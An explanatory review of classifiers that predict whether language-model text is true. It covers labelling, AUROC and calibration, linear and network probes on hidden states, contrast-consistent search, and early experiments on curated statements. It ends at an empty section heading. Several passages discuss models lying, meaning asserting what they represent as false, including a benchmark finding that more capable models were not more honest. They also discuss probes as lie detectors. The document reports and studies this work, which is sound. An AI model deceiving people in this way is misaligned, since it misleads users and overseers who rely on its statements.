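# Predicting whether generated text is true: classifiers over internal representations and their robustness

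## What these classifiers predict and how they are scored

Large language models write fluent text whether or not it is true. A truth classifier is a much smaller program that scores how likely a statement or answer is to be true. Some truth classifiers use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Others use only the probabilities the model gives to its output words, or only the text. If activations differ between true and false text, software could flag a wrong answer without a search engine or a human checker, and might also catch a model asserting something that it represents as false. Researchers began training such classifiers in earnest around 2022 and 2023, and much of the work since then tests how well they work when the topic, wording or situation changes.

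### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Consider the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." A language model first cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word here is one token, the sentence has eight, counting the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the eight lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every list. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the update for token i at layer l is

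h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here a is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and f is the contribution of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The list h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so this short sentence produces 256 hidden states and about a million numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on some of those numbers while leaving the language model unchanged.

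Attention in these models lets a token's hidden state depend only on that token and the ones before it. So "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia" produce identical hidden states up to the word "in", and a probe reading any token before the country name cannot tell which sentence is true. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only the last position has access to the entire input, which is why many probes read the last token, such as a sentence's final full stop.

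A token's access to earlier tokens does not guarantee that its hidden state contains information about whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for this information using two runs of the same model. One prompt ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict, and the other replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto". They copied hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each shifted the output from FALSE towards TRUE. States at the city name had an effect, as expected, but so did states at the end of the statement and its full stop. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, so the difference must have come from earlier in the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, still object to reading the last token by default,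 because a signal from several tokens back may not survive to the end.

### Three different targets

Papers in this field use "truthfulness" to mean at least three things. The simplest is statement truth, where the model reads a sentence that someone else wrote and the label is whether that sentence is factually correct. Marks and Tegmark consider only this kind of truth, and they note that "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) extend statement truth to sums such as "37 + 15 = 52."

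Answer correctness concerns text that the model wrote itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024), the model answers a question, and its response is labeled 1 or 0 by comparison with a reference answer. The resulting dataset is specific to that model, since another model would write different answers and get different labels. The label often depends on only a word or two. In a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, it depends on "Hartford", which Orgad and colleagues call the exact answer, meaning the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct.

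Classifying a statement as a lie also requires some measure of what the model itself represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes with the intent that the receiver accept it. As a stand-in for belief, they use the model's answer under neutral questioning, provided that it stays consistent across several prompts. They count a sincerely stated false belief as an inaccuracy rather than a lie. Across 27 models, they found that training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60), so more accurate models are not necessarily more honest.

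The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" shows how the labels diverge.

| Situation | Statement truth | Answer correctness | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads it in a list of facts | True | No label: there is no question | No label: the model asserts nothing |
| The model writes it when asked for Australia's capital, and its neutral answers also name Canberra | True | Correct | No |
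| The model writes it when asked for New Zealand's capital, and its neutral answers name Canberra as Australia's | True | Incorrect | No |
| The model writes it in order to mislead, and its neutral answers name Sydney | True | Correct if the question was about Australia | Yes |

Definitions of lying also differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently states as a default assistant. By that standard, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist and writes that the government faked the Moon landing is lying, even though the sentence fits the character. Ren and colleagues exclude obvious role-play from their benchmark.

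The three labels mostly coincide in easy test sets, because a model that has learned the facts and has no incentive to mislead will write sentences that are true, correct and sincere. A classifier that scores well on these sets could therefore be predicting any of the three.

### Where the labels come from

To label statements as true or false, researchers usually fill a template from a database. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, for example, took cities from the GeoNames gazetteer and medicines from DrugBank. These labels are rarely wrong, but they may not match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that met almost no text about Bissau may have no internal basis for classifying it as true or false, in which case the example gives a probe no signal to learn from. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore add a third label, "neither", and represent it with sentences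 about invented places. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the simple, uncontroversial statements in their own datasets cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

A model's free-form answers can be labelled only after it generates them. The easiest method is to measure word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a score originally meant for summaries, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and answers scoring below a cut-off count as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule, at the common cut-off of 0.3, with human judgement on 200 answers. ROUGE-L flagged 96% of the answers that people judged wrong, but people agreed that the answer was wrong in only 40% of the cases it flagged. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and a model judge disagreed, so these rates are not typical. A correct full sentence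 shares only a small fraction of its words with a one-word reference, which helps explain why ROUGE-L flagged so many correct answers.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found the opposite bias when they fitted the cut-off to human labels. The cut-off fell to 0.1 or lower, and most of ROUGE-L's mistakes were then wrong answers it accepted. Among 300 answers from Mistral-7B, it accepted 81 wrong ones and rejected 12 right ones. The two results are compatible because overlap is a poor guide to correctness, and the cut-off determines which kind of mistake dominates.

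A second language model can act as judge. It handles rewording better, but its verdicts can depend heavily on its instructions. Suppose the reference says "Hartford" and the answer says "Hartford, on the Connecticut River". The river is real but absent from the reference. A judge told to flag everything the reference does not support will reject the answer, while one told to look for contradictions and false claims will accept it. Valjakka and colleagues tried both instructions on seven judges. Under the stricter one, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the roughly 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had accepted. Under the other, it wrongly rejected 40 and missed 17 real errors. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed between the two, whereas the small Llama-3-8B erred toward accepting answers and missed 117 errors. Judges can also agree closely with people. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that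 answer questions about images, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of cases. Since agreement varies this much, a judge that works in one setting still needs to be checked against human labels in another.

Human annotation provides that check, but it costs money and annotators also disagree. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators labelled the same 300 answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 with the better instructions reached a kappa of 0.62 to 0.78 with the main annotator, depending on which model had written the answers. Systematic labelling mistakes, such as a bias against long answers, are worse for this field than random ones because a classifier can score better by reproducing them.

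### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

A classifier usually returns a number for each answer. The most common summary of how well these scores separate correct answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if four correct answers score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and four wrong answers score 0.75, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, there are 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Only one pair is in the wrong order (0.70 against 0.75), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means that the classifier separates the two groups well but gives the wrong answers higher scores.

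To act on the scores, a user has to choose a threshold and accept every answer above it as correct. Accuracy is the share of all answers that receive the right label. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.68 | 87.5% | 80% | 100% |
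| 0.78 | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |

The AUROC is 0.94 in every row. Studies of error detection often compute precision and recall for the wrong answers instead. For the ROUGE-L figures above, this gives a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.96.

Accuracy also depends on the proportion of answers that are wrong. In Valjakka and colleagues' human-labelled data, 72% of answers were wrong on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 30% were wrong on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A classifier that rejects every answer would therefore have an accuracy of 72% on HotpotQA and 30% on TriviaQA, but an AUROC of 0.5 on both. AUROC is preferred for this reason, but when it compares answers to different questions, a classifier can still score well by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore also compares correct and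 incorrect answers to the same question, so that question difficulty cannot help the classifier.

A score can rank statements well even when its threshold is useless. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. The model answered YES every time, and because half the conclusions were valid, its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet the gap between its internal scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. All the gaps were on the YES side of zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on logical structures other than those being tested raised accuracy to 81%.

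Calibration is a separate property. If a classifier is calibrated, about 30% of the items it scores at 0.3 are positive. The eight scores above average 0.74 although only half the answers are correct, so they are too high as probabilities. Squaring all eight would change every score but not the AUROC. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false output, the detector with the second-highest AUROC (a modest 0.64) gave most items scores between 0.05 and 0.20, but the actual rate of false output among them ranged from 39% to 69%. Many probes are also poorly calibrated, because their raw output is a distance from a dividing line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that converting this distance to a number between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability, and that a score of 0.5 could reflect either an uncertain model or a weak probe.

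### In-domain tests, transfer and robustness

An in-domain test uses held-out items from the training dataset. A transfer test uses another dataset, topic or kind of text. Scores on the two tests can differ greatly. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and got nearly perfect AUROC on held-out sentences from the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards. On negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

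Robustness is narrower because it concerns only changes that should not affect the label, such as a paraphrase, a spelling mistake, a translation or an irrelevant passage placed before the statement. Researchers can measure it over a whole dataset, by comparing AUROC or accuracy before and after the change, or item by item, by counting how many verdicts flip. These measures can disagree. If a paraphrase lowered all eight scores in the example by 0.2, the AUROC would stay at 0.94, but at a threshold of 0.68 two correct answers would now fail and accuracy would drop from 87.5% to 75%. Villuri and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy closely followed how far the scores had shifted from the threshold, while ranking quality varied far less.

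Thresholds also tend to work less well on new datasets. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) chose thresholds on one question-answering dataset and applied them unchanged to three others, for 96 transfers per method. Its own score, which uses only the output probabilities of a single response, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and on wrong answers) of 69% after transfer. The other methods were below 65%, and guessing gives 50%. A high AUROC on a new dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on the old one will still work.

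## How the classifiers are built

Building a probe takes little computing power. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. The hard part is making choices that look routine, such as how to split the data or which layer to use, because a careless choice can inflate the score.

### Labelled text and hidden states

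Many studies still follow the method that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. For example, they took a table of facts about chemical elements and wrote two sentences for each element, a true one from its own row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and a false one with a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They covered five topics this way and added a set of scientific facts that ChatGPT wrote and two people checked, for a total of 6,084 sentences.

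For answer correctness, Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B and used the same model to judge the answers. It classed 235 as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals. Anyone training a probe on these answers must decide how to treat the refusals, all of which came from questions about events after the model's training data ended. Nearly all such questions name a year, so if refusals counted as wrong answers, a probe could score well partly by recognising questions about recent events.

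The builder then sets some data aside for testing. Marks and Tegmark held out a random 20% of their statements, but a random split leaves statements very similar to the test statements in the training set. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Villuri and colleagues used logic problems with 30 structures and 20 versions of each, and held out one structure at a time.

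Next, the language model processes each text in a single forward pass (one run through all the layers). This produces the hidden states of every layer, so testing 30 layers takes no more model runs than testing one. For each question, Kazei stored the last token's state at 29 depths, with 2,048 numbers at each depth. The total across all questions was about 47 million numbers.

The choice of token affects what the probe predicts. Azaria and Mitchell used the last token of a finished statement. Kazei used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so that probe predicts whether the coming answer will be right. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, averaged the states of all the answer's tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's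 attention step. Probes on many heads had chance accuracy, while the best one reached 83.3% on held-out question–answer pairs.

Some components of a hidden state vary far more than others, so most pipelines standardise each component by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Kazei also compressed the 2,048 components to 16 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. The means, standard deviations and principal components have to be computed from the training data alone, or information about the test items leaks into the probe.

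### Choosing a layer

Builders can't tell in advance which layer will work best, so they test every layer with five-fold cross-validation. For each layer, they divide the training data into five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and rotate until every part has served as the test. They keep the layer with the highest mean AUROC. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the best layer was 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B, and that neighbouring layers did nearly as well. Builders also commonly average the probes of several layers to improve on a single one.

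The best layer's score overstates how well the probe will do on new data, because the highest of 30 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Kazei warns that this selection alone can produce a lead of a couple of percentage points over a text-only classifier. Nested cross-validation removes the bias by choosing the layer for each test fold using only the other folds. When Villuri and colleagues did this for Qwen3-0.6B, they selected layer 18 in all 30 folds, and the AUROC stayed within 0.001 of the non-nested estimate. Choosing the layer on a separate development set, as in *LUMOS* (2026), also removes the bias but leaves fewer labelled examples for training and testing.

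### Logistic regression, difference of means and discriminant analysis

A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The methods differ in how they find w. Logistic regression turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1,

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ [ −yᵢ log p(xᵢ) − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ]

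Here yᵢ is 1 for a true item and 0 for a false one. The sum grows when the probe gives a high score to a false item or a low score to a true one. The first term is L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and a smaller C strengthens this penalty relative to the sum. Regularisation matters because a hidden state can have more components than the training set has examples. In that case some choice of weights will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

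Lee and colleagues tested the effect of regularisation using prepared correct and incorrect answers, across three models and three datasets. Mean AUROC was 0.928 without regularisation and 0.952 with C set to 0.001. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose C by cross-validation from four values between 0.001 and 1. Kazei had only 16 components left to weight and set C to 1.

Difference of means needs no optimisation. With μ₁ as the average hidden state of the true items and μ₀ as that of the false ones,

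w = μ₁ − μ₀

Linear discriminant analysis corrects this direction for the spread of the data:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies around its own class's mean and how the components vary together.

A small example shows what the correction does. Suppose hidden states have two components and both classes are Gaussian. The class means differ by δ = (2, 1), and the within-class covariance is diagonal with entries 9 and 0.25. The first component has the larger gap between the classes, but its standard deviation is also larger, at 3 compared with 0.5 for the second.

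For any weights w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·δ, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. Subtract the score of a random false item from that of a random true one, and the result has mean w·δ and twice that variance. AUROC is the chance that this result is positive, so

AUROC = Φ( w·δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

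| Weights | w | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component only | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 5 | 6.02 | 0.72 |
| Second component only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Discriminant analysis | (0.22, 4) | 4.44 | 2.11 | 0.93 |

Difference of means gives the first component twice the weight of the second because its gap is twice as large, which lets in most of the first component's noise. This method does worse than ignoring the first component. Discriminant analysis divides each gap by the component's variance (2/9 and 1/0.25), which gives the second component 18 times the weight of the first. Under these assumptions, no other linear weighting has a higher AUROC.

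The two directions in the example are about 60 degrees apart, and real ones can differ as much. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei measured 63 degrees between the difference of means and the logistic regression direction for refusals and wrong answers. In the data of Lee and colleagues, difference of means had a mean AUROC of 0.834, and discriminant analysis reached 0.920. The discriminant analysis result depended on *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. For 4,096 components, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples. Logistic regression does not estimate this matrix, which may partly explain why it did even better.

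Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis. They regard this as a drawback when the aim is to find the direction along which a model represents truth. If another feature, such as topic, overlaps with the truth direction, both methods tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference. The tilt helps on data like the training set but may hurt on other data. If the two variances in the example are swapped and the old weights are kept, the AUROC of discriminant analysis falls to 0.60, while that of difference of means rises to 0.87. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the covariance correction only when they tested on the same dataset they had trained on. Other designs add a second direction or a third verdict for statements that are neither true nor false.

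### The SAPLMA network

Azaria and Mitchell called their method SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. It replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), with 256 units  
h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), with 128 units  
h₃ = ReLU(W₃h₂ + b₃), with 64 units  
p(x) = σ(w·h₃ + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the network separate true from false statements with a curved boundary. Without it, the four steps would reduce to a single weighted sum. For a 4,096-component hidden state, the network has about 1.09 million trainable numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

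Azaria and Mitchell trained the network for five passes through the data and did not tune its settings. To check for memorisation, they also trained it on shuffled labels. Training accuracy was 62.5% on the shuffled labels and 86.4% on the real ones. They concluded that the network lacks the capacity to memorise its training set. But it has a million parameters for roughly 5,000 sentences, so the short training seems a likelier explanation for the low accuracy on shuffled labels. Either way, the gap indicates that the network found some regularity in the real labels.

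Later papers use the name SAPLMA loosely. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, for instance, describe it as a logistic probe on the last layer, so two results under that name may come from different classifiers.

### Contrast-consistent search

All of these probes learn from labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns a yes–no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The model processes both, giving two hidden states, φ⁺ and φ⁻.

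The most obvious difference between the two states is the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state and does the same for the "No" states. A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. Answering 0.5 to everything would make this term zero, so the second term rewards a confident choice. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Since training can end at different solutions, Burns and colleagues ran it from 10 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for the first pair.

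The loss does not determine which side means "true", because a probe that gives true statements low scores and false ones high scores fits as well as one that does the opposite. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so a sentence joining them with "and" must also be false, and the side it falls on is the "false" side.

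Across five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy. Supervised logistic regression on the same kind of hidden states reached 83.7%, so doing without labels lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Azaria and Mitchell also object that the method is awkward to run on text as a model writes it, because it needs two versions of every statement and training data from the same dataset as the test.

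### Setting the threshold

A threshold should be chosen from *out-of-fold* scores, where each item is scored by a probe that did not train on it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), whose probe gives high scores to errors, uses the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is the share of errors flagged minus the share of sound items flagged. The index treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, and two thresholds can tie. For the eight scores in the AUROC example earlier, thresholds of 0.68 and 0.78 both have an index of 0.75, although one accepts a wrong answer and the other rejects a correct one. A more cautious option in the same paper is the 99th percentile of the sound items' scores, which flags only about 1% of them.

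Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier, SAPLMA, on template sentences and then tested it on 245 statements written by the model OPT-6.7b. Accuracy at layer 28 was 64% with the usual threshold of 0.5. They then fitted a new threshold of 0.88 on 30% of these statements, and accuracy on the other 70% was 71%.

Burns and colleagues set thresholds for their output-based comparison without labels, choosing them so that half of the predictions were positive. This raised accuracy by about 5% on average, but it relies on knowing that half of the items are positive. A user checking a chatbot's answers does not know that proportion in advance.

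### Classifiers that see only text

If a dataset's wording predicts the labels, a probe can score well without using anything specific to the model's internal states. Researchers test for this by training a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and folds.

The simplest version counts words. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives each word in a text the weight

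(times the word occurs in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

A word that occurs in almost every text, like "the", gets a weight near zero, while a rare name gets a high one. Each text is represented as a list of these weights, which logistic regression uses to classify it. Kazei built this classifier from the questions alone, then three more from features such as the year a question mentions, its subject area and its expected difficulty. Kazei credits the probe only with its improvement over the best of these four classifiers.

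Hussain and Kantarcioglu use TF-IDF differently, to measure the similarity between the false answer and the reference answer. Because this score requires the reference, it cannot be used to check a new answer. They use it to show how much of a dataset's label can be inferred from the wording.

Word counts ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish "Paris is larger than Rome" from "Rome is larger than Paris". A text encoder such as BERT can tell them apart because it is itself a language model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers. Azaria and Mitchell left BERT unchanged and fed its numbers into the same network they used for hidden states, so that only the input differed. Villuri and colleagues also left their encoder unchanged. Fine-tuning instead adds an output layer to the encoder and adjusts the encoder's weights on the labelled examples.

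A probe that beats TF-IDF must use more than vocabulary. If a strong encoder matches the probe, the result is harder to interpret, because the encoder may be using clues in the wording or may have learned the same facts from its own training text.

### Scores from output probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole text. This is a poor measure of truth because every additional token makes the product smaller. OPT-6.7b gave the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a probability about 400,000 times lower than the false sentence "Humans don't need water". Averaging corrects for length. For a text of T tokens u₁ to u_T, the mean token log-probability is

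(1/T) · Σₜ log P(uₜ | all earlier tokens)

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines perplexity as the exponential of the negative mean token log-probability. Averaging doesn't correct for rare words or unusual phrasing, and a fluent falsehood can still score well. In Kazei's data, the mean log-probability was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for the rest, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.86, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

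Researchers measure P(True) by asking a model directly whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to A. With no worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities tended to lie near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, rather than how well the probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. In another version, the model also saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. This helped on short answers but less on code and mathematical word problems.

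P(True) resembles a linear probe. Haller and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the two options to add up to 1. The result equals σ(m), where m is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two options. Villuri and colleagues point out that when each option is a single token, this gap is a weighted sum of the components of the final hidden state. P(True) takes these weights from the model's output layer, whereas a trained probe learns its weights from labelled examples.

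Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They labeled each question by sampling 30 answers, and they added a new output to the model for the prediction. Because they trained the whole model along with this output, the result is a fine-tuned classifier rather than a probe.

A further family of scores measures whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. Suppose ten sampled answers about the capital of Connecticut contain seven versions of "Hartford", two of "New Haven" and one of "Bridgeport". The simplest score is the share that agrees with the answer under test, here 0.7 for Hartford. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether one answer implies another, and computes

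H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. With natural logarithms, H is 0.80 in this case, and it would be 0 if all ten answers agreed. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, measures how far the other samples contradict the answer. All of these scores miss an error that the model repeats every time. Some researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids the repeated sampling at test time.

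### Access and cost

The table assumes that the model under test has just written the answer and that the software saved the data each method needs. If the text came from another source, probes and log-probabilities require one more run of the model.

| Method | What it needs from the answering model | Truth labels for training | Extra runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, difference of means, discriminant analysis, SAPLMA | Hidden states | Yes | None |
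| Contrast-consistent search | Hidden states | No, except to settle which side is "true" | Two, one for "Yes" and one for "No" |
| TF-IDF classifier | Text | Yes | None |
| Text encoder | Text | Yes | None, but one run of the encoder |
| Mean token log-probability | Probabilities of the tokens it wrote | No | None |
| P(True) | Probabilities of two answer options | No, though labelled examples in the prompt help | One |
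| P(True) with five samples | Text and probabilities of two options | No, though labelled examples in the prompt help | Four more answers and one judgement |
| Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT | Text of repeated answers | No | Often ten more answers, plus runs of a comparison model |

Generating another answer requires a forward pass for each new token, so repeated sampling takes far more compute than P(True), which requires only a single judgement. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that, once the features are available, SAPLMA adds 111 milliseconds per prompt and a logistic classifier that uses only summaries of the token probabilities adds 2 milliseconds. Probes can also produce a score before the model writes any of its answer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a probe that used only the question had nearly the same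 AUROC as P(True) on the two larger models.

Hidden states are available to anyone who runs an open model, but companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text and sometimes token probabilities. An outsider can still give a closed model's answer to an open model and train a probe on the open model's hidden states, which can work well. On the logic problems that Qwen3-0.6B always answered with YES, a probe on Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.964, while one on the larger Phi-3.5-mini reached 0.990. But the Phi probe measures what Phi represents about the problem, so it cannot show whether Qwen represented its own answer as false.

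## Experiments on curated true and false statements

If hidden states carry a general signal for truth, a probe that learns it from sentences about companies should also work on sentences about cities. The first experiments tested this with short, unambiguous sentences, mostly built from templates.

### Holding out a topic

Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset has 1,458 sentences about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 about general scientific facts. About half are true, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and the rest are false, such as "Indium is in the Lanthanide group". Azaria and Mitchell held out each topic in turn when they trained SAPLMA, so memorising which city belongs to which country could not help. They tried five of the 32 layers in each of two early open models from Meta. The table gives the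 accuracy averaged over topics.

| Layer | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 71.1% |

Accuracy for LLaMA2-7b was highest at the earliest layer Azaria and Mitchell tried, so the peak may lie earlier still. Accuracy varied even more by topic than by layer. At layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b, it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the models' training data contained more about cities and companies than about elements and animals. If so, some low scores reflect facts the models never learned, rather than a signal that fails to transfer across topics.

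Prompting OPT-6.7b for a verdict worked much worse. It averaged 54% accuracy when the prompt included three or five labelled examples from the test topic. Comparing the probability of a sentence after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" gave 56%. These results suggested that the model's hidden states held information that did not appear in its outputs, but OPT-6.7b had not been trained to follow instructions, so prompting it was an easy baseline to beat.

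Burns and colleagues used a broader set of ten datasets, many of which are not about facts, such as film reviews to classify as positive or negative, news articles to sort by topic and story endings to choose between. The models' own outputs averaged 67.2% accuracy after calibration, four points less than contrast-consistent search. The improvement from contrast-consistent search was almost 13 points for T5 and under 2 for UnifiedQA, while RoBERTa lost 2 points. GPT-J, the only one of the models that writes text from left to right as current chatbots do, reached just 61.7%.

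They also placed questions with wrong answers before the real one, to see whether misleading context affected the probe. UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence that a probe can stay accurate while outputs get worse comes from a single model.

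### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark returned to simple factual statements and controlled the sentences more tightly. Their cities dataset has 1,496 sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They kept cities with more than 500,000 people and wrote one true and one false sentence about each. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. Otherwise a probe might have learned that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

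Other templates cover translations of Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false) and comparisons of numbers between 51 and 99. Marks and Tegmark also negated sentences with "not" and joined pairs of city sentences with "and" or "or". They made each half of an "and" sentence true independently with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that the whole sentence is true half the time.

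On Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. This held for logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search. The two topics share almost no words, so a cue tied to one topic cannot explain the result.

A probe might still be measuring how expected the text is. Truth correlates with the log-probability that Llama-2-70B gives the sentence, at 0.95 for the Spanish translations and 0.85 for the city sentences. When the sentences are negated, the correlations become negative, at −0.89 for translations and −0.63 for cities. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false.

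Marks and Tegmark used this reversal as a control. They trained probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes classified the Spanish translations well but did worse than chance on datasets where probable text tends to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better, so they must use something besides probability.

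### Why probes failed on negated sentences

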